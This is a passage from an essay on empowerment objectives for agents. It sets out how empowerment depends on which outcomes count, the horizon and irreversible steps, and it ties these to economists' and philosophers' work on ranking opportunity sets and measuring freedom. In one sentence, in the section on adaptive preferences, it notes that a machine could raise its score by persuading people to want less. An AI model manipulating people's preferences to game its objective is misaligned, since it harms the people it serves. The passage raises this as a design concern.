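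Sampling also brings back the problem of idle actions. In the corridor with "forward", "stay" and "back", only one sequence in 59,049 reaches the furthest square, so 1,000 random sequences would include it about 1.7% of the time. Adding the dead button lowers that chance to 0.1%. The button doesn't change exact empowerment, but it lowers an estimate based on random sequences. Salge and colleagues see some benefit in this bias towards outcomes that are easy to find, because the agent is less likely to lose an outcome it can reach by several routes.

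### When are two outcomes different?

The corridor has 11 outcomes only if the agent's final square is all that matters. Suppose the agent can move forward, stay, move back or press a button, and that we can vary what the button does and what the agent senses.

| What the agent senses | Distinct outcomes after ten steps | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is at the closed end | 2 | 1 |
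| Its final square | 11 | 3.46 |
| Its final square, and whether the button has left a light on | 21 | 4.39 |
| Its final square, and how many times it has pressed the button | 66 | 6.04 |
| Its square after every step | 17,303 | 14.08 |
| Every action it has taken | 1,048,576 | 20 |

The light adds ten outcomes, one for each square the agent can reach if it uses one step to press the button. A door in the corridor that led to a small room with a doctor in it would add one outcome. As with the toothpaste caps, someone could leave the light out of what the agent senses, but they would first have to decide that the light doesn't matter.

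*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with communication. If one agent's replies depend on the messages another sends, the sender can control what it later senses by choosing what to send. A sender with 1,024 possible messages could get up to 10 bits of empowerment from a single exchange, nearly three times what the agent in the corridor gets from ten steps. The two agents could keep exchanging meaningless messages without ever doing anything useful together.

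When the agent senses its square after every step, walking out and back counts as a different outcome from standing still. Reversing actions then inflate the count again, though the dead button still adds nothing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of this kind, which covers the whole course of events and lets a person react to what happens along the way. That may be right for people, who often care how they got somewhere. Removing reversing actions from the count is therefore a judgement about what matters.

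When the agent senses every action it has taken, each action sequence produces a different outcome. Every square in the corridor then scores 20 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful and well informed that they had to work through more limited beings to play any meaningful part in human affairs.

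A continuous world raises the same difficulty even for an agent that senses only its position. If the agent's steps varied even slightly in length, nearly every sequence would end at a different point. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to simulations of this kind, so that the agent can't tell very similar results apart. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also adds noise, and it lets a designer choose which parts of the future state the agent should try to control. The amount of noise determines how different two results must be to count separately. The limits of a real robot's sensors and motors might supply a sensible amount, but in a simulation the designer has to choose it.

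An agent's sensors might instead evolve. Klyubin and colleagues simulated this with an agent on a grid that had a signal source at its centre, selecting the sensors that gave the agent the most four-step empowerment. Up to 11 squares from the source, the best sensors were clusters of detectors that roughly located it. From 12 squares out, they were arcs that showed only its direction. So empowerment can help to decide what an agent should sense. But the researchers had to subtract a small penalty for each detector, because empowerment alone would not have favoured a simple sensor over a more complicated one that did equally well.

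Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows at the start. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If it knows where it is, it can choose among four predictable positions and has 2 bits of empowerment. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict its position after any move and has 0 bits, even though it can still move in all four directions.

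Klyubin and colleagues used a robot dog as a physical example. The dog tilted its head at random every two seconds, and an infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front. The researchers sometimes put a book there. Knowing whether the book was present increased the dog's empowerment, because tilting its head affected the sensor differently when the book was there. The researchers then bred a simple two-state memory, selecting the versions that gave the dog the most empowerment. When knowing about the book made a significant difference, the best memories gave the dog nearly as much empowerment as that knowledge would have.

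This use of empowerment is promising because nobody had to tell the dog that books were important. But an agent can mistake its own ignorance for a lack of control. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent with a poor model of part of its world will predict uncertain results there, so it may avoid a place it could control well after exploring it.

### How far ahead should the agent look?

Even if everyone agrees on which outcomes count as different, the best position depends on the horizon. Suppose the corridor is 21 squares long and closed at both ends, and the agent can move forward, move back or stay still.

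| Horizon | Outcomes at either end | Outcomes in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 3 |
| 10 steps | 11 | 21 |
| 20 steps | 21 | 21 |

With a horizon of one step, every square except the two ends is equally good, so an agent one square from the end has no reason to move. With ten steps, the middle is best. With twenty, the agent can reach every square from every other, so it has no reason to prefer any of them. Looking further ahead therefore doesn't always improve the agent's choices. The same thing happens in the ten-by-ten maze if the agent looks 100 steps ahead.

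The horizon also determines whether the agent will accept a temporary loss. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator chasing its prey. The chase uses time and energy, which reduces what the predator can do in the next few minutes, but eating the prey lets it live longer and do more. A predator that maximised short-term empowerment might stay where it was and starve. Klyubin and colleagues think that with a long enough horizon, maximising empowerment would include specific pursuits like this one. But in a small world, a long horizon can also give every state the same empowerment, and there is no general rule for choosing a horizon that is neither too short nor too long.

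### Steps the agent cannot take back

In the block world, the agent that could neither climb nor fly could walk on nine squares at the surface, but its estimated empowerment also included underground places it could reach by digging. Digging down would have meant giving up the surface, because the agent could not have climbed back out. It usually stayed at the surface, since its estimated empowerment would have been lower in a hole.

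In other worlds, an agent that maximises empowerment would take the irreversible step. Suppose a hatch in the floor at the closed end of the corridor opens into a hall so large that the agent can't reach its walls in ten steps. The agent can walk in four directions in the hall, but it can't climb back up. From the hatch, it can end up on any of 11 squares in the corridor after ten steps. It can also use one step to drop and the other nine to reach any of 181 squares in the hall, for a total of 192. Once in the hall, it can use all ten steps for walking and reach 221 squares.

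An agent that always moves to the state with the most empowerment will therefore drop into the hall. The corridor may have led to a town a thousand squares away, but the town was beyond the agent's horizon, so losing it doesn't lower the count.

Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only places from which the agent could return to where it started. This would fix the case of the agent that can't climb, because underground places would no longer count, but it would make the hatch problem worse. The agent standing on the hatch would have only 11 outcomes, while the agent in the hall would still have 221, since it can walk back to its landing place from all of them. The objective would register the loss only if it compared what the agent can do after the drop with what it could do before, as penalties for irreversible change do.

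A ladder from the landing place back up to the hatch would also solve the problem, because the agent could return to the corridor and eventually get to the town. But over ten steps, the ladder would add only 10 outcomes to the 221 in the hall, which would increase empowerment by about 0.06 bits, less than a light switch would.

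## Can sets of options be ranked without judging the options?

In a world without noise, empowerment ranks an agent's situations by how many different outcomes the agent can bring about. Economists arrived at the same rule while trying to measure freedom of choice. They call the options open to a person her opportunity set, and ask when one set offers more freedom than another. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that anyone who accepts three plausible assumptions must rank the sets by counting their options. Hardly anyone likes this result, including Pattanaik and Xu, and the debate since then has largely been about which assumption is wrong.

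### Three axioms that leave only counting

Sen's lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987) distinguishes the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) deals with the intrinsic value, so its axioms don't mention what a person wants or would choose.

Here A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that A and B offer the same. The sign ∪ joins two sets.

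| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | All sets with only one option offer the same freedom | {x} ~ {y} |
| Some choice | Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone | {x, y} ≻ {x} |
| Independence | Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare, and nor does taking it away again | A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, for any z in neither A nor B |

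Pattanaik and Xu also assume that the ranking is transitive, so if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The axioms imply that any two sets can be compared, so they don't assume this separately.

The proof begins by showing that sets of the same size offer the same freedom. Take {train, bus} and {bicycle, boat}. By the no-choice axiom, {train} ~ {bicycle}, and adding the bus to both gives {train, bus} ~ {bicycle, bus}. In the same way, {bus} ~ {boat}, and adding the bicycle to both gives {bicycle, bus} ~ {bicycle, boat}. So the two original sets are equal. The general argument is a short induction:

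1. All sets with one option are equal, by the no-choice axiom.
2. Suppose that all sets with *n* options are equal, and let A and B each have *n* + 1.
3. If A and B share an option, remove it from both. The sets that remain have *n* options each, so they are equal, and by independence A and B are equal too.
4. If A and B share nothing, swap one option in A for one from B. The new set shares an option with A and another with B, so by step 3 it is equal to both, and A ~ B.

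It remains to show that larger sets offer more freedom. The some-choice axiom gives {a, x} ≻ {a}. Independence preserves this comparison as the same options are added to both sides, one at a time, so any set offers more freedom with x than without it. If A has more options than B, we can remove options from A until the sizes match. Each removal reduces freedom, and the remaining set offers as much freedom as B, so A ≻ B.

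Pattanaik and Xu call their axioms plausible but their conclusion "naive". Their example of two travellers shows why. One can travel by train or by car, and the other by blue car or by red car. Each has two options, so by the theorem they are equally free, although the second has little choice about how to travel. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Cote (2021) reports that Pattanaik and Xu found the result absurd and later gave up some of the conditions that produced it.

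Most people seem more comfortable with counting. *Freedom counts* (2025) describes a survey in which 4,902 participants in ten countries compared opportunity sets as spectators. An overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake, and a large majority ranked the sets by rules based on size, though not all by the same one. This is some evidence that counting is close to the everyday idea of freedom, but a rule that works for ordinary comparisons can still fail when the options are all dreadful or nearly identical.

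### How much each axiom contributes

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the axioms one at a time to find out which is responsible for the result. He begins with the some-choice axiom, because people can dispute that a second option always adds freedom, but few would deny that it at least doesn't take any away. He then drops the half of the independence axiom that allows removing options.

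| Assumptions, in addition to the no-choice axiom | Rankings that satisfy them |
|---|---|
| Some choice, and independence | By number of options |
| A second option never reduces freedom, and independence | By number of options, or all sets equal |
| A second option never reduces freedom, and adding the same option to two sets never reverses their order | By number of options up to some limit |

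In a ranking with a limit of three, for example, three toothpastes offer more freedom than two, but a thousand offer no more than three. This is an improvement on plain counting, but three toothpastes still offer as much freedom as three careers. With the no-choice axiom, even these much weaker assumptions allow only counting, counting up to a limit, or treating all sets as equal.

Foster compares the method to the academic officials in an old joke, who can count but can't read. If we know nothing about the options except that they are different, we can't do much better than count them. But we usually know more than that, and Foster thinks anyone who wants to ignore this information has to explain why.

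### Bad options and good ones

Sen objects to the no-choice axiom on the grounds that a set of bad options should not offer as much freedom as an equally large set of good ones. Foster describes a graduate called Jill who would most like to be a civil engineer. If engineering were the only career open to her in one country, and a job she detests were the only one in another, the axiom would imply that she is equally free in both. The theorem extends this to larger sets, so she would be freer with four jobs she detests than with three she would love.

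Cote defends the axiom and finds it hard to imagine giving it up. Someone who can do only one thing has no choice, and so no freedom, however pleasant that thing may be. On this view, better options make a person's freedom more valuable but don't increase it.

The two positions are closer than they look, because both accept that Jill is better off in the country where she can be an engineer. They disagree about whether to call this a difference in freedom. For someone choosing a machine's objective, the name matters less than the fact that counting options leaves the difference out.

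Another approach is to rank sets by their best option. Foster shows that this is the only ranking that satisfies four conditions: one-option sets are ranked by the person's preferences, an extra option never reduces freedom, adding the same option to two sets never reverses their order, and a single option at least as good as each of two sets is at least as good as the two combined. Ranking sets this way is a response to Sen's objection, but it gives no value to choice itself. If engineering is the career Jill likes best, she has as much freedom when it is her only possible career as when she can choose it from a list of fifty.

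Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied several compromises that give some weight to both the number of options and their quality. One ranks sets by their best option and uses number to break ties, while another ranks them by number and uses the best option to break ties. If Jill prefers engineering to teaching and teaching to law, the quality-first rule ranks {engineering} above {teaching, law}, and the number-first rule does the opposite. They also considered ranking one set above another only when both criteria give the same ranking, which avoids prioritising either criterion but leaves many pairs of sets unranked.

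Averaging the two has an odd consequence. Suppose one set has three options, the best of which is worth 7, and another has four, the best of which is worth 5. Their averages are 5 and 4.5. Now add an option worth 8 to both. The averages become 6 and 6.5, so the order has reversed even though both sets gained the same thing. Economists are still proposing compromises. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, for example, combine the diversity of a person's options with her own preferences. (Other rankings allow for several preferences that she might turn out to have.)

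### A train and two cars

The car example is a problem for the independence axiom rather than the no-choice axiom. Someone who can travel only by train plausibly has as much freedom as someone who can travel only by blue car. If both are given a red car, the first person gains a new way to travel, while the second gains a new colour. How much an option adds therefore depends on what is already in the set, which the independence axiom does not allow.

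*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) proposes comparing sets by their range instead of by the number of options in them. Suppose the options are walks that differ only in length. A choice between 1 km and 10 km has a range of 9 km, while a choice among 1, 2, 3 and 4 km has a range of only 3 km, so the set with two walks ranks higher. Adding every length in between to that set wouldn't increase its range, even though it would matter to someone who wants to walk 5 km. Perhaps for this kind of reason, Klemisch-Ahlert also looks for ways to settle conflicts between range and number.

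Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a more flexible measure in 2002. They give a weight to each possible feature of an option, and a set's diversity is the total weight of the features found among its options, counting each feature once. Suppose that being a car and being a train each have a weight of 1, and that each colour has a weight of 0.01. Adding a blue car to a set that contains only a red car then increases its diversity by 0.01, while adding a red train instead increases it by 1.

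| Opportunity set | Number of options | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Green train | 1 | 1.01 |
| Blue car | 1 | 1.01 |
| Green train, red car | 2 | 2.02 |
| Blue car, red car | 2 | 1.02 |

In this example, all one-option sets rank equally and a set of two options always ranks above a set containing only one of them, so the no-choice and some-choice axioms both hold. Independence fails because adding a red car to two equally ranked sets makes them unequal. Counting options is the special case of this measure in which no two options share a feature and each has the same total weight.

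Someone has to choose the weights, though. A car collector might give colour a much larger weight than a commuter would. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher, 2015) extends Nehring and Puppe's measure to sets of lotteries, an extension needed when many people choose at once and each person's results depend on the others. Sher also discusses what kind of value judgement the approach requires. Judging that two things are different is weaker than judging that one is better, but the designer still has to make that weaker judgement.

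Even when we agree on how different the options are, intuitive rules for diversity can contradict each other. If we can add one of two options to a set, it seems reasonable that the one less similar to its nearest neighbour in the set should add more freedom. Cote reports that Martin van Hees proved this rule incompatible with a transitive ranking once there are at least four options. To see the contradiction, suppose that four villages lie along a road at 0, 1, 5 and 6 km, and that villages are less similar the further apart they are.

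- {0, 1, 6} and {1, 5, 6} share the villages at 1 and 6. The village at 0 is 1 km from its nearest neighbour in the shared pair, and so is the village at 5. The sets are equal.
- {0, 1, 6} and {0, 5, 6} share the villages at 0 and 6. The villages at 1 and 5 are each 1 km from their nearest neighbour. These sets are equal too.
- {0, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} share the villages at 5 and 6. The village at 0 is 5 km from its nearest neighbour, and the village at 1 is only 4 km away. So {0, 5, 6} offers more freedom.

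The first two comparisons imply that {0, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are equal, but the third contradicts this. The contradiction shows that looking only at the nearest neighbour is too simple, not that diversity is impossible to measure. Nehring and Puppe's totals are ordinary numbers, so ranking sets by them can't produce a cycle.

### Traffic lights in Albania

Philosophers have had a similar dispute without the axioms. In his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, Charles Taylor compares Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Only some people in Britain worship in public, whereas nearly everyone has to stop at traffic lights. Four red lights a day would stop a London driver about 1,460 times a year, while a ban on weekly worship would stop her 52 times. Counting restricted acts might therefore suggest that Albania was the freer country,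 which Taylor thinks is absurd because religion matters far more to people than driving through a junction without stopping. He thinks freedom is important because people have purposes, and some purposes are more important than others.

Ian Carter argues in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that we can measure a person's overall freedom without valuing each thing she is free to do. Part of his approach is to count combinations of actions instead of single actions. *Positive and Negative Liberty*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article Carter co-wrote, explains that a law backed by punishment may leave someone physically able to break it, but removes every combination of breaking it and then doing what the punishment prevents. If the penalty for worship is ten years in prison, the ban removes every plan that includes worshipping today and living at home next year. A red light removes very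 few plans, since the driver can do almost everything she intended a minute later. So a purely physical measure need not rank Albania, which banned religion but had few traffic lights, as freer than Britain, although it would be a coincidence if such measures always agreed with our views about which freedoms matter.

Carter also has to explain why anyone should want to know how much freedom a person has overall. Will Kymlicka argues that nobody needs to. If the freedom to worship is important, we already have a reason to protect it, and it adds nothing to say that protecting it increases people's total freedom. Carter replies that freedom has non-specific value, which means that we have reasons to want more of it that aren't reasons to want the freedom to do any particular thing. Cote sets out four arguments he gives for this:

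- A prisoner on the day of release is glad to be free without having any one activity in mind.
- People change their goals and can't foresee all of them, so they need freedom to pursue whatever they come to want.
- A liberal state should stay neutral between ways of life, so it shouldn't decide which freedoms are worth having.
- People need a range of choices to live a life of their own making.

Non-specific value is different from final value. Carter himself compares freedom to money, which we want more of before we know how we will spend it, but only because we can spend it. His argument about changing goals repeats the argument from ignorance and depends on people eventually having goals. The argument from neutrality limits what a state may do and doesn't imply that every freedom is equally good. The released prisoner is a more direct example, but he presumably expects some of his new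 options to be worth taking, and he would be much less pleased with a choice among a million identical cells.

The argument about autonomy comes closest to showing that options have more than instrumental value, since having alternatives is part of choosing one's own life. But even autonomy requires enough worthwhile alternatives, not an endlessly growing number. Defenders of non-specific value need not claim otherwise. Shnayderman (2019), in *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation*, takes the claim to be only that more freedom is better, other things being equal, up to some high level.

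### Measuring freedom by its size

Carter starts from a formula by Hillel Steiner. If other people leave someone free to perform F actions and prevent her from performing U others, her freedom is F / (F + U). Matthew Kramer squares the numerator, because he thinks what people can do should matter more than what others prevent them from doing. The two formulas can give considerably different results.

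| Actions left open (F) | Actions prevented (U) | Steiner: F / (F + U) | Kramer: F² / (F + U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 81 |

By Steiner's formula, someone who can do ten things is freer than someone who can do ninety if other people prevent some of the second person's actions and none of the first's. Cote points out that many other formulas also rise with the number of actions left open and fall with the number prevented, so we can't use these two conditions to determine which formula is right.

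Carter then weights each action by how much space and time the action and its foreseeable consequences take up. If you can start an avalanche by clapping your hands and I can't, being able to clap adds more to your freedom than to mine. He counts overlapping consequences only once, so being able to fire the same shot with either hand counts as little more than one action. He thinks this also explains why two cars offer less freedom than a car and a train, since journeys in the two cars would take up much the same space.

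Cote replies that overlap in space has little to do with similarity. Two pizzerias at opposite ends of a city are in separate places, but eating at one is very like eating at the other. A Thai restaurant and a Korean restaurant next door to each other offer much more variety. Someone at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess, which are very different activities even though her body does much the same thing in the same place.

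Kramer and Shnayderman defend a partly evaluative measure, on which a person's freedom depends on both the physical extent of what she can do and the value of her particular freedoms. It could give the freedom to worship more weight than the freedom to cross a junction immediately, while still counting both. Carter objects that this mixes the value of particular freedoms with the value of freedom as such, which is what we wanted to measure.

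Shnayderman answers that we often let values influence a measure of quantity when the things we are measuring differ in kind. For example, we could measure the food on a table by volume, by calories or by how full it would make someone, and we choose calories largely because we care about energy and obesity. He argues that the specific value of freedoms can be an ingredient in a measure of overall freedom, much as hydrogen is an ingredient in water, and we don't measure the water in a glass by measuring its hydrogen and then adding something else.

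This is a fair reply to the charge of confusion, but accepting it means giving up on ranking sets without judging the options. If we measure food in calories because of what food is for, we also have to know what freedom is for before we can measure it.

### What the theorem means for an objective

An unrestricted objective counts every option alike, which is almost exactly what the no-choice axiom requires. A designer who wants such an objective, and who also wants each new option to add value whatever else is in the set, must rank sets by counting their options. Empowerment in a noiseless world satisfies all three axioms, so Sen's objections and those based on diversity also apply to it. The theorem shows the designer which assumption to give up to meet each objection.

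But it doesn't give the designer a reason to accept the axioms, or imply that an agent should seek more freedom as the axioms define it. Someone can agree that one set offers more freedom than another and still think the second is better, either because its options are better or because having fewer options sometimes helps.

The theorem also assumes the list of options is already given. If the designer lists "car" once instead of once per colour, the example of the two cars no longer arises and all three axioms look reasonable again. Merging works for options that are virtually the same, but not for a bus and a tram, which are too different to merge and too similar to count as fully separate. So, as with empowerment, someone has to decide when two options are different.

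A ranking is also not enough for an agent that faces uncertainty. Suppose the agent can have four options for certain, or take an even chance of having ten or one. If its objective is the number of options, the gamble is better because it averages 5.5. If its objective is the logarithm of the number, as in empowerment, the agent should refuse the gamble, because it averages 1.66 bits and the certain four are worth 2. Both objectives satisfy the axioms because both rank sets by size, so the axioms can't determine which choice is right.

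Foster notes that Bossert also criticises Pattanaik and Xu for assuming that people have complete control over what they choose, and so never end up with a bad option by accident. An occupancy agent sometimes takes even a fatal action, so an extra bad option can harm it.

One way to rank sets of options requires no judgement about how good or how different the options are. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if A contains everything in B, and all other pairs are left unranked. This works for the traveller at the inn if she looks two hours beyond her arrival, because from the junction she can then get to every place she could get to from the hamlet, plus three villages. If she looks only one hour ahead, she can be in the hamlet only if she takes the hamlet road, and in the villages only if she takes the other road. Neither set contains the other, so she must either assume that all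 six places count alike or decide which of them matter to compare the sets.

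## How can an objective count only useful options?

The traveller has another way to compare the two roads. She can list what she might need when she arrives, judge how likely each need is, and ask how well each set of places would meet it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gives a model of this kind of choice. Someone chooses a set of options now and will pick one option from it later, but doesn't yet know what she will want. The set is worth the average, over the needs she may turn out to have, of the best option it offers for each need. (Kreps writes of future tastes. In the model, a taste or a need is anything that determines how good each option would be.)

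### Ten bakeries or one of each

Suppose the traveller must choose between two towns. On arrival she will need exactly one of three things, bread, a doctor or a post office, and each is equally likely. One town has ten bakeries and nothing else. The other has one bakery, one doctor and one post office. An option scores 1 for a need it meets and 0 for a need it doesn't. Then

value of a set = the sum, over all needs, of (probability of the need) × (score of the set's best option for that need).

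| Town | Bread | Doctor | Post office | Value | Number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bakeries | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 10 |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Counting options ranks the first town higher, by ten to three. Kreps's model ranks the second higher, because she will buy her bread from only one bakery and the other nine can't treat her or post a letter. No change in the probabilities would put the first town ahead, because the second meets every need on the list at least as well. The two would tie only if she were certain to need bread.

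The nine extra bakeries would be useful if shops were often shut. Suppose each shop is closed with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is a half, at least one of the ten bakeries is almost sure to be open, so the first town still scores about 1/3, while the second drops to 1/2. Once the probability rises above about two-thirds, the first town scores higher. The value of a duplicate therefore depends on how likely the original is to fail.

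Comparing sets of options need by need can settle some cases even when the possible needs conflict. Foster says that one set offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if it does at least as well under every preference the person might turn out to have. In his example, Kamala is sometimes in the mood for films with dancing and would rather avoid fight scenes, and sometimes the reverse, so her two rankings of the films are exact opposites. A pair of films containing her favourite for each mood still beats any pair from the middle of her list, however likely each mood is.

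This assumes that she learns her mood before she picks a film. Foster gives the film with the most dancing a value of 5 in the first mood and −5 in the second. The film with the most fighting has values of −3 and 3, and a film in between has a value of 0 in both moods. If she learns her mood first and the moods are equally likely, having both extreme films to choose from gives her an average value of 4, and the middle one adds nothing because she would never pick it. If she has to pick first, each film averages 0, and the middle one is the only film with no risk of a negative value. So the same option can be useless or useful depending on when the agent finds out what it needs.

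### Where the average comes from

Kreps doesn't simply assume that people average over needs. He starts from how someone ranks sets and shows when her ranking can be explained in this way. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, restate his result for comparisons between a set and its own subsets. If those comparisons are consistent with one another, only two further conditions are necessary:

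1. A set is at least as good as any part of it.
2. If an option improves a set, it also improves any smaller set contained in that one.

A bakery that would improve a town with a doctor and a post office would also improve a town with only a doctor. The reverse need not hold, because a new bakery improves a town that has none but adds nothing to a town that has ten. The independence axiom behind the counting theorem doesn't allow the same addition to improve one town but not the other.

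The result shows only that a person who satisfies the conditions behaves *as if* she had a list of possible needs. She may have no such list in mind, and if she does, it may be a bad one. Someone who prepares only for bear attacks can satisfy the conditions as well as someone who prepares for every likely illness, so the conditions don't help anyone designing an objective decide which needs to include.

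### From one goal to plain counting

If the list contains only one need, and the agent is certain to have it, a set of options is worth exactly as much as its best option. The doctor whose patient is in the hamlet, for example, gains nothing from the three villages, and maximising the value of her options is the same as pursuing her goal.

At the other extreme, suppose there are *N* conceivable options, and each meets a need that no other option can meet. If all the needs are equally likely, a set of *k* options is worth *k*/*N*, so ranking sets by value is the same as ranking them by how many options they contain. An unrestricted objective is therefore also an average over needs, in which the traveller is as likely to need the thousandth shade of toothpaste cap as a doctor.

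Foster describes another way to arrive at counting, which treats every possible ranking of the options as equally likely and scores each option by the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. The average value of a set with *k* options is then *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). With 99 conceivable options, the two versions compare as follows.

| Options in the set | One need for each option (value × 99) | Every ranking equally likely |
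|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 90.9 |

Both versions rank sets by size, but they rank two alternatives differently where the counting theorem left the choice open: four options for certain, or an even chance of ten or one. The first version ranks the gamble higher, as a plain count does. The second ranks the certain four higher, because they are worth 80 and the gamble is worth about 70 on average. Once somebody has specified the needs, the model determines which alternative is better.

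Nehring and Puppe add that an agent with settled preferences can't treat every extra option as an improvement. If she would always choose a car over a cart, whatever her circumstances, then adding a cart to a set that already contains a car doesn't improve the set. Anyone who says the cart gives her more freedom has to suppose that she might one day prefer it.

The two sides in this dispute can therefore use the same formula. They disagree about which needs belong on the list and how much weight each should get. Turner and colleagues' POWER also fits the formula, with reward functions in place of needs.

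### Her own preferences, or a reasonable person's

The obvious source for the list is the person who has the options. Sugden (2005) notes in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* that economists conventionally treat each person's preferences as her own standard of value and as the standard for judging how policies affect her. If she knows exactly what she wants, only her best option counts, which is the single-need extreme. If Foster's graduate Jill is undecided between teaching and engineering, both careers count. Using a person's own preferences also means the designer doesn't have to decide what is good for her.

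People may come to want only what they can already get. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* examines this problem for rankings that value options by how well they satisfy a person's preferences. A girl whose village has never had a school may give reading no weight, so building a school would add nothing to the measured value of her options. A machine with such an objective could also raise its score by persuading people to want less instead of improving what they have.

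An alternative is to ask what a reasonable person might want. Nehring and Puppe credit Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982) with an early version of this approach. Pattanaik and Xu's *On Preference and Freedom* (1998) bases rankings of sets of options on the preferences a reasonable person might have. This is a large change for Pattanaik and Xu, who had proved the counting theorem from axioms that made no use of preferences.

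Suppose a government bans worship, and one citizen is certain she will never want to worship. If an objective counts only options that serve preferences she might actually have, the ban takes nothing from her. If it counts options that serve any preference a reasonable person could have, she has lost something, since many reasonable people want to worship. Nehring and Puppe call the first kind of preference probable and the second possible, and they connect the second with the view that opportunities have value in themselves.

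Many people will think that she has indeed lost something. But the weights in the average can then no longer be her probabilities, because the probability that she will want to worship is zero. They have to express how important it is that she could, and somebody has to decide that. A machine that gave such options much weight might also give up things she will need to preserve things she won't. (Whether freedom of choice has this kind of value at all is in dispute. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out conditions for its having such value, and uses a variation on a theorem by Jones and Sugden to argue that they can't all be true.)

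It is also hard to say which preferences count as reasonable. Suppose it is reasonable to choose a room by price alone or by comfort alone. A cheap inn scores 10 for price and 0 for comfort, a grand hotel scores 0 and 10, and a guest house scores 6 for both. Neither preference would lead someone to choose the guest house, but a person who cares equally about price and comfort would choose it, since it averages 6 and the others average 5. Nehring and Puppe suggest that if two preferences are possible, those in between should be possible too. They find this natural if "possible" means reasonable, but less natural if it means probable, since a person may be sure that she will care only about price or only about comfort.

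Each preference added to the list of reasonable preferences can make more options count. If every ranking of the options is reasonable, the measure counts every option. So the standard of reasonableness changes the result only if it excludes some preferences, and people are likely to argue about those.

### Counting the options that matter

Given a list of preferences, one could try to avoid weights by counting only the options that make a difference. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential to a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. On one interpretation, these are the options ranked first by at least one reasonable preference. To compare two sets, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined set, and check which original set contains more of them. This method counts all options equally if every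 option is always essential, and ranks sets by their best option if exactly one option in each set is essential.

A case they give, retold here with jobs, shows how much this depends on details. A northern town offers work as a baker, carpenter or teacher, and a southern town offers work as a nurse or clerk. Four reasonable people rank the five jobs from best to worst.

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
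| 1 | baker, nurse, clerk, carpenter, teacher |
| 2 | baker, carpenter, teacher, clerk, nurse |
| 3 | nurse, teacher, carpenter, clerk, baker |
| 4 | clerk, carpenter, baker, teacher, nurse |

When all five jobs are available, the favourites are baker, nurse and clerk. Two of these are in the south and one is in the north, so Puppe and Xu's rule ranks the south higher. One of the rules in Pattanaik and Xu's 1998 paper instead counts the favourites within each town, leaving out any that nobody would choose over the other town's jobs. All three northern jobs and both southern ones count, so this rule ranks the north higher, by three to two.

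In Kreps's model, the value of each town depends on how likely Jill is to turn out like each of these people, and how much she would mind getting her second choice. If she is equally likely to resemble any of them, and a job scores 4 when it is someone's favourite and one point less for each place below that, the north averages 3.5 and the south 3. If she cares only about getting her favourite, the towns tie. The two counting rules may disagree because neither uses this information.

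Puppe and Xu's rule can also rank one set of options above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Suppose there are three slow trains, of which one suits people who want quiet, another views and the third food, and an express that is better than all of them in every respect. A bicycle suits people who want exercise, and a boat suits people who want sea air.

- The three slow trains beat the bicycle and boat by three to two.
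- The bicycle and boat beat the express by two to one.
- The express beats the three slow trains by one to nothing, because none of them is essential when the express is available.

An agent that followed this ranking could keep exchanging one set of options for another and end up with the set it started with. Puppe and Xu prove that their rule avoids such cycles only if the essential options in every set are the ones placed highest by a single ranking of all the options, with ties allowed. That allows little of the variety in preferences that made the idea attractive. Kreps's averages, like the diversity totals for cars and trains, can't produce a cycle.

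### Lists and observed choices

A designer could specify which options are acceptable. Puppe and Xu discuss a person who can't rank her options but can always tell whether one is at least as good as the status quo. The options that pass this test are essential, and if none passes, all of them are. One acceptable option outranks any number of unacceptable ones, and two acceptable options outrank one. This ranking is easy to build, and it is consistent because it sorts the options into only two classes.

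Listing the useful options doesn't solve the problem of the ten bakeries. All thirteen shops in the two towns are useful, so they all belong on the list, and the town with ten bakeries still scores higher. To avoid giving credit for nine bakeries the traveller won't visit, the designer has to list needs and judge how well each option meets them.

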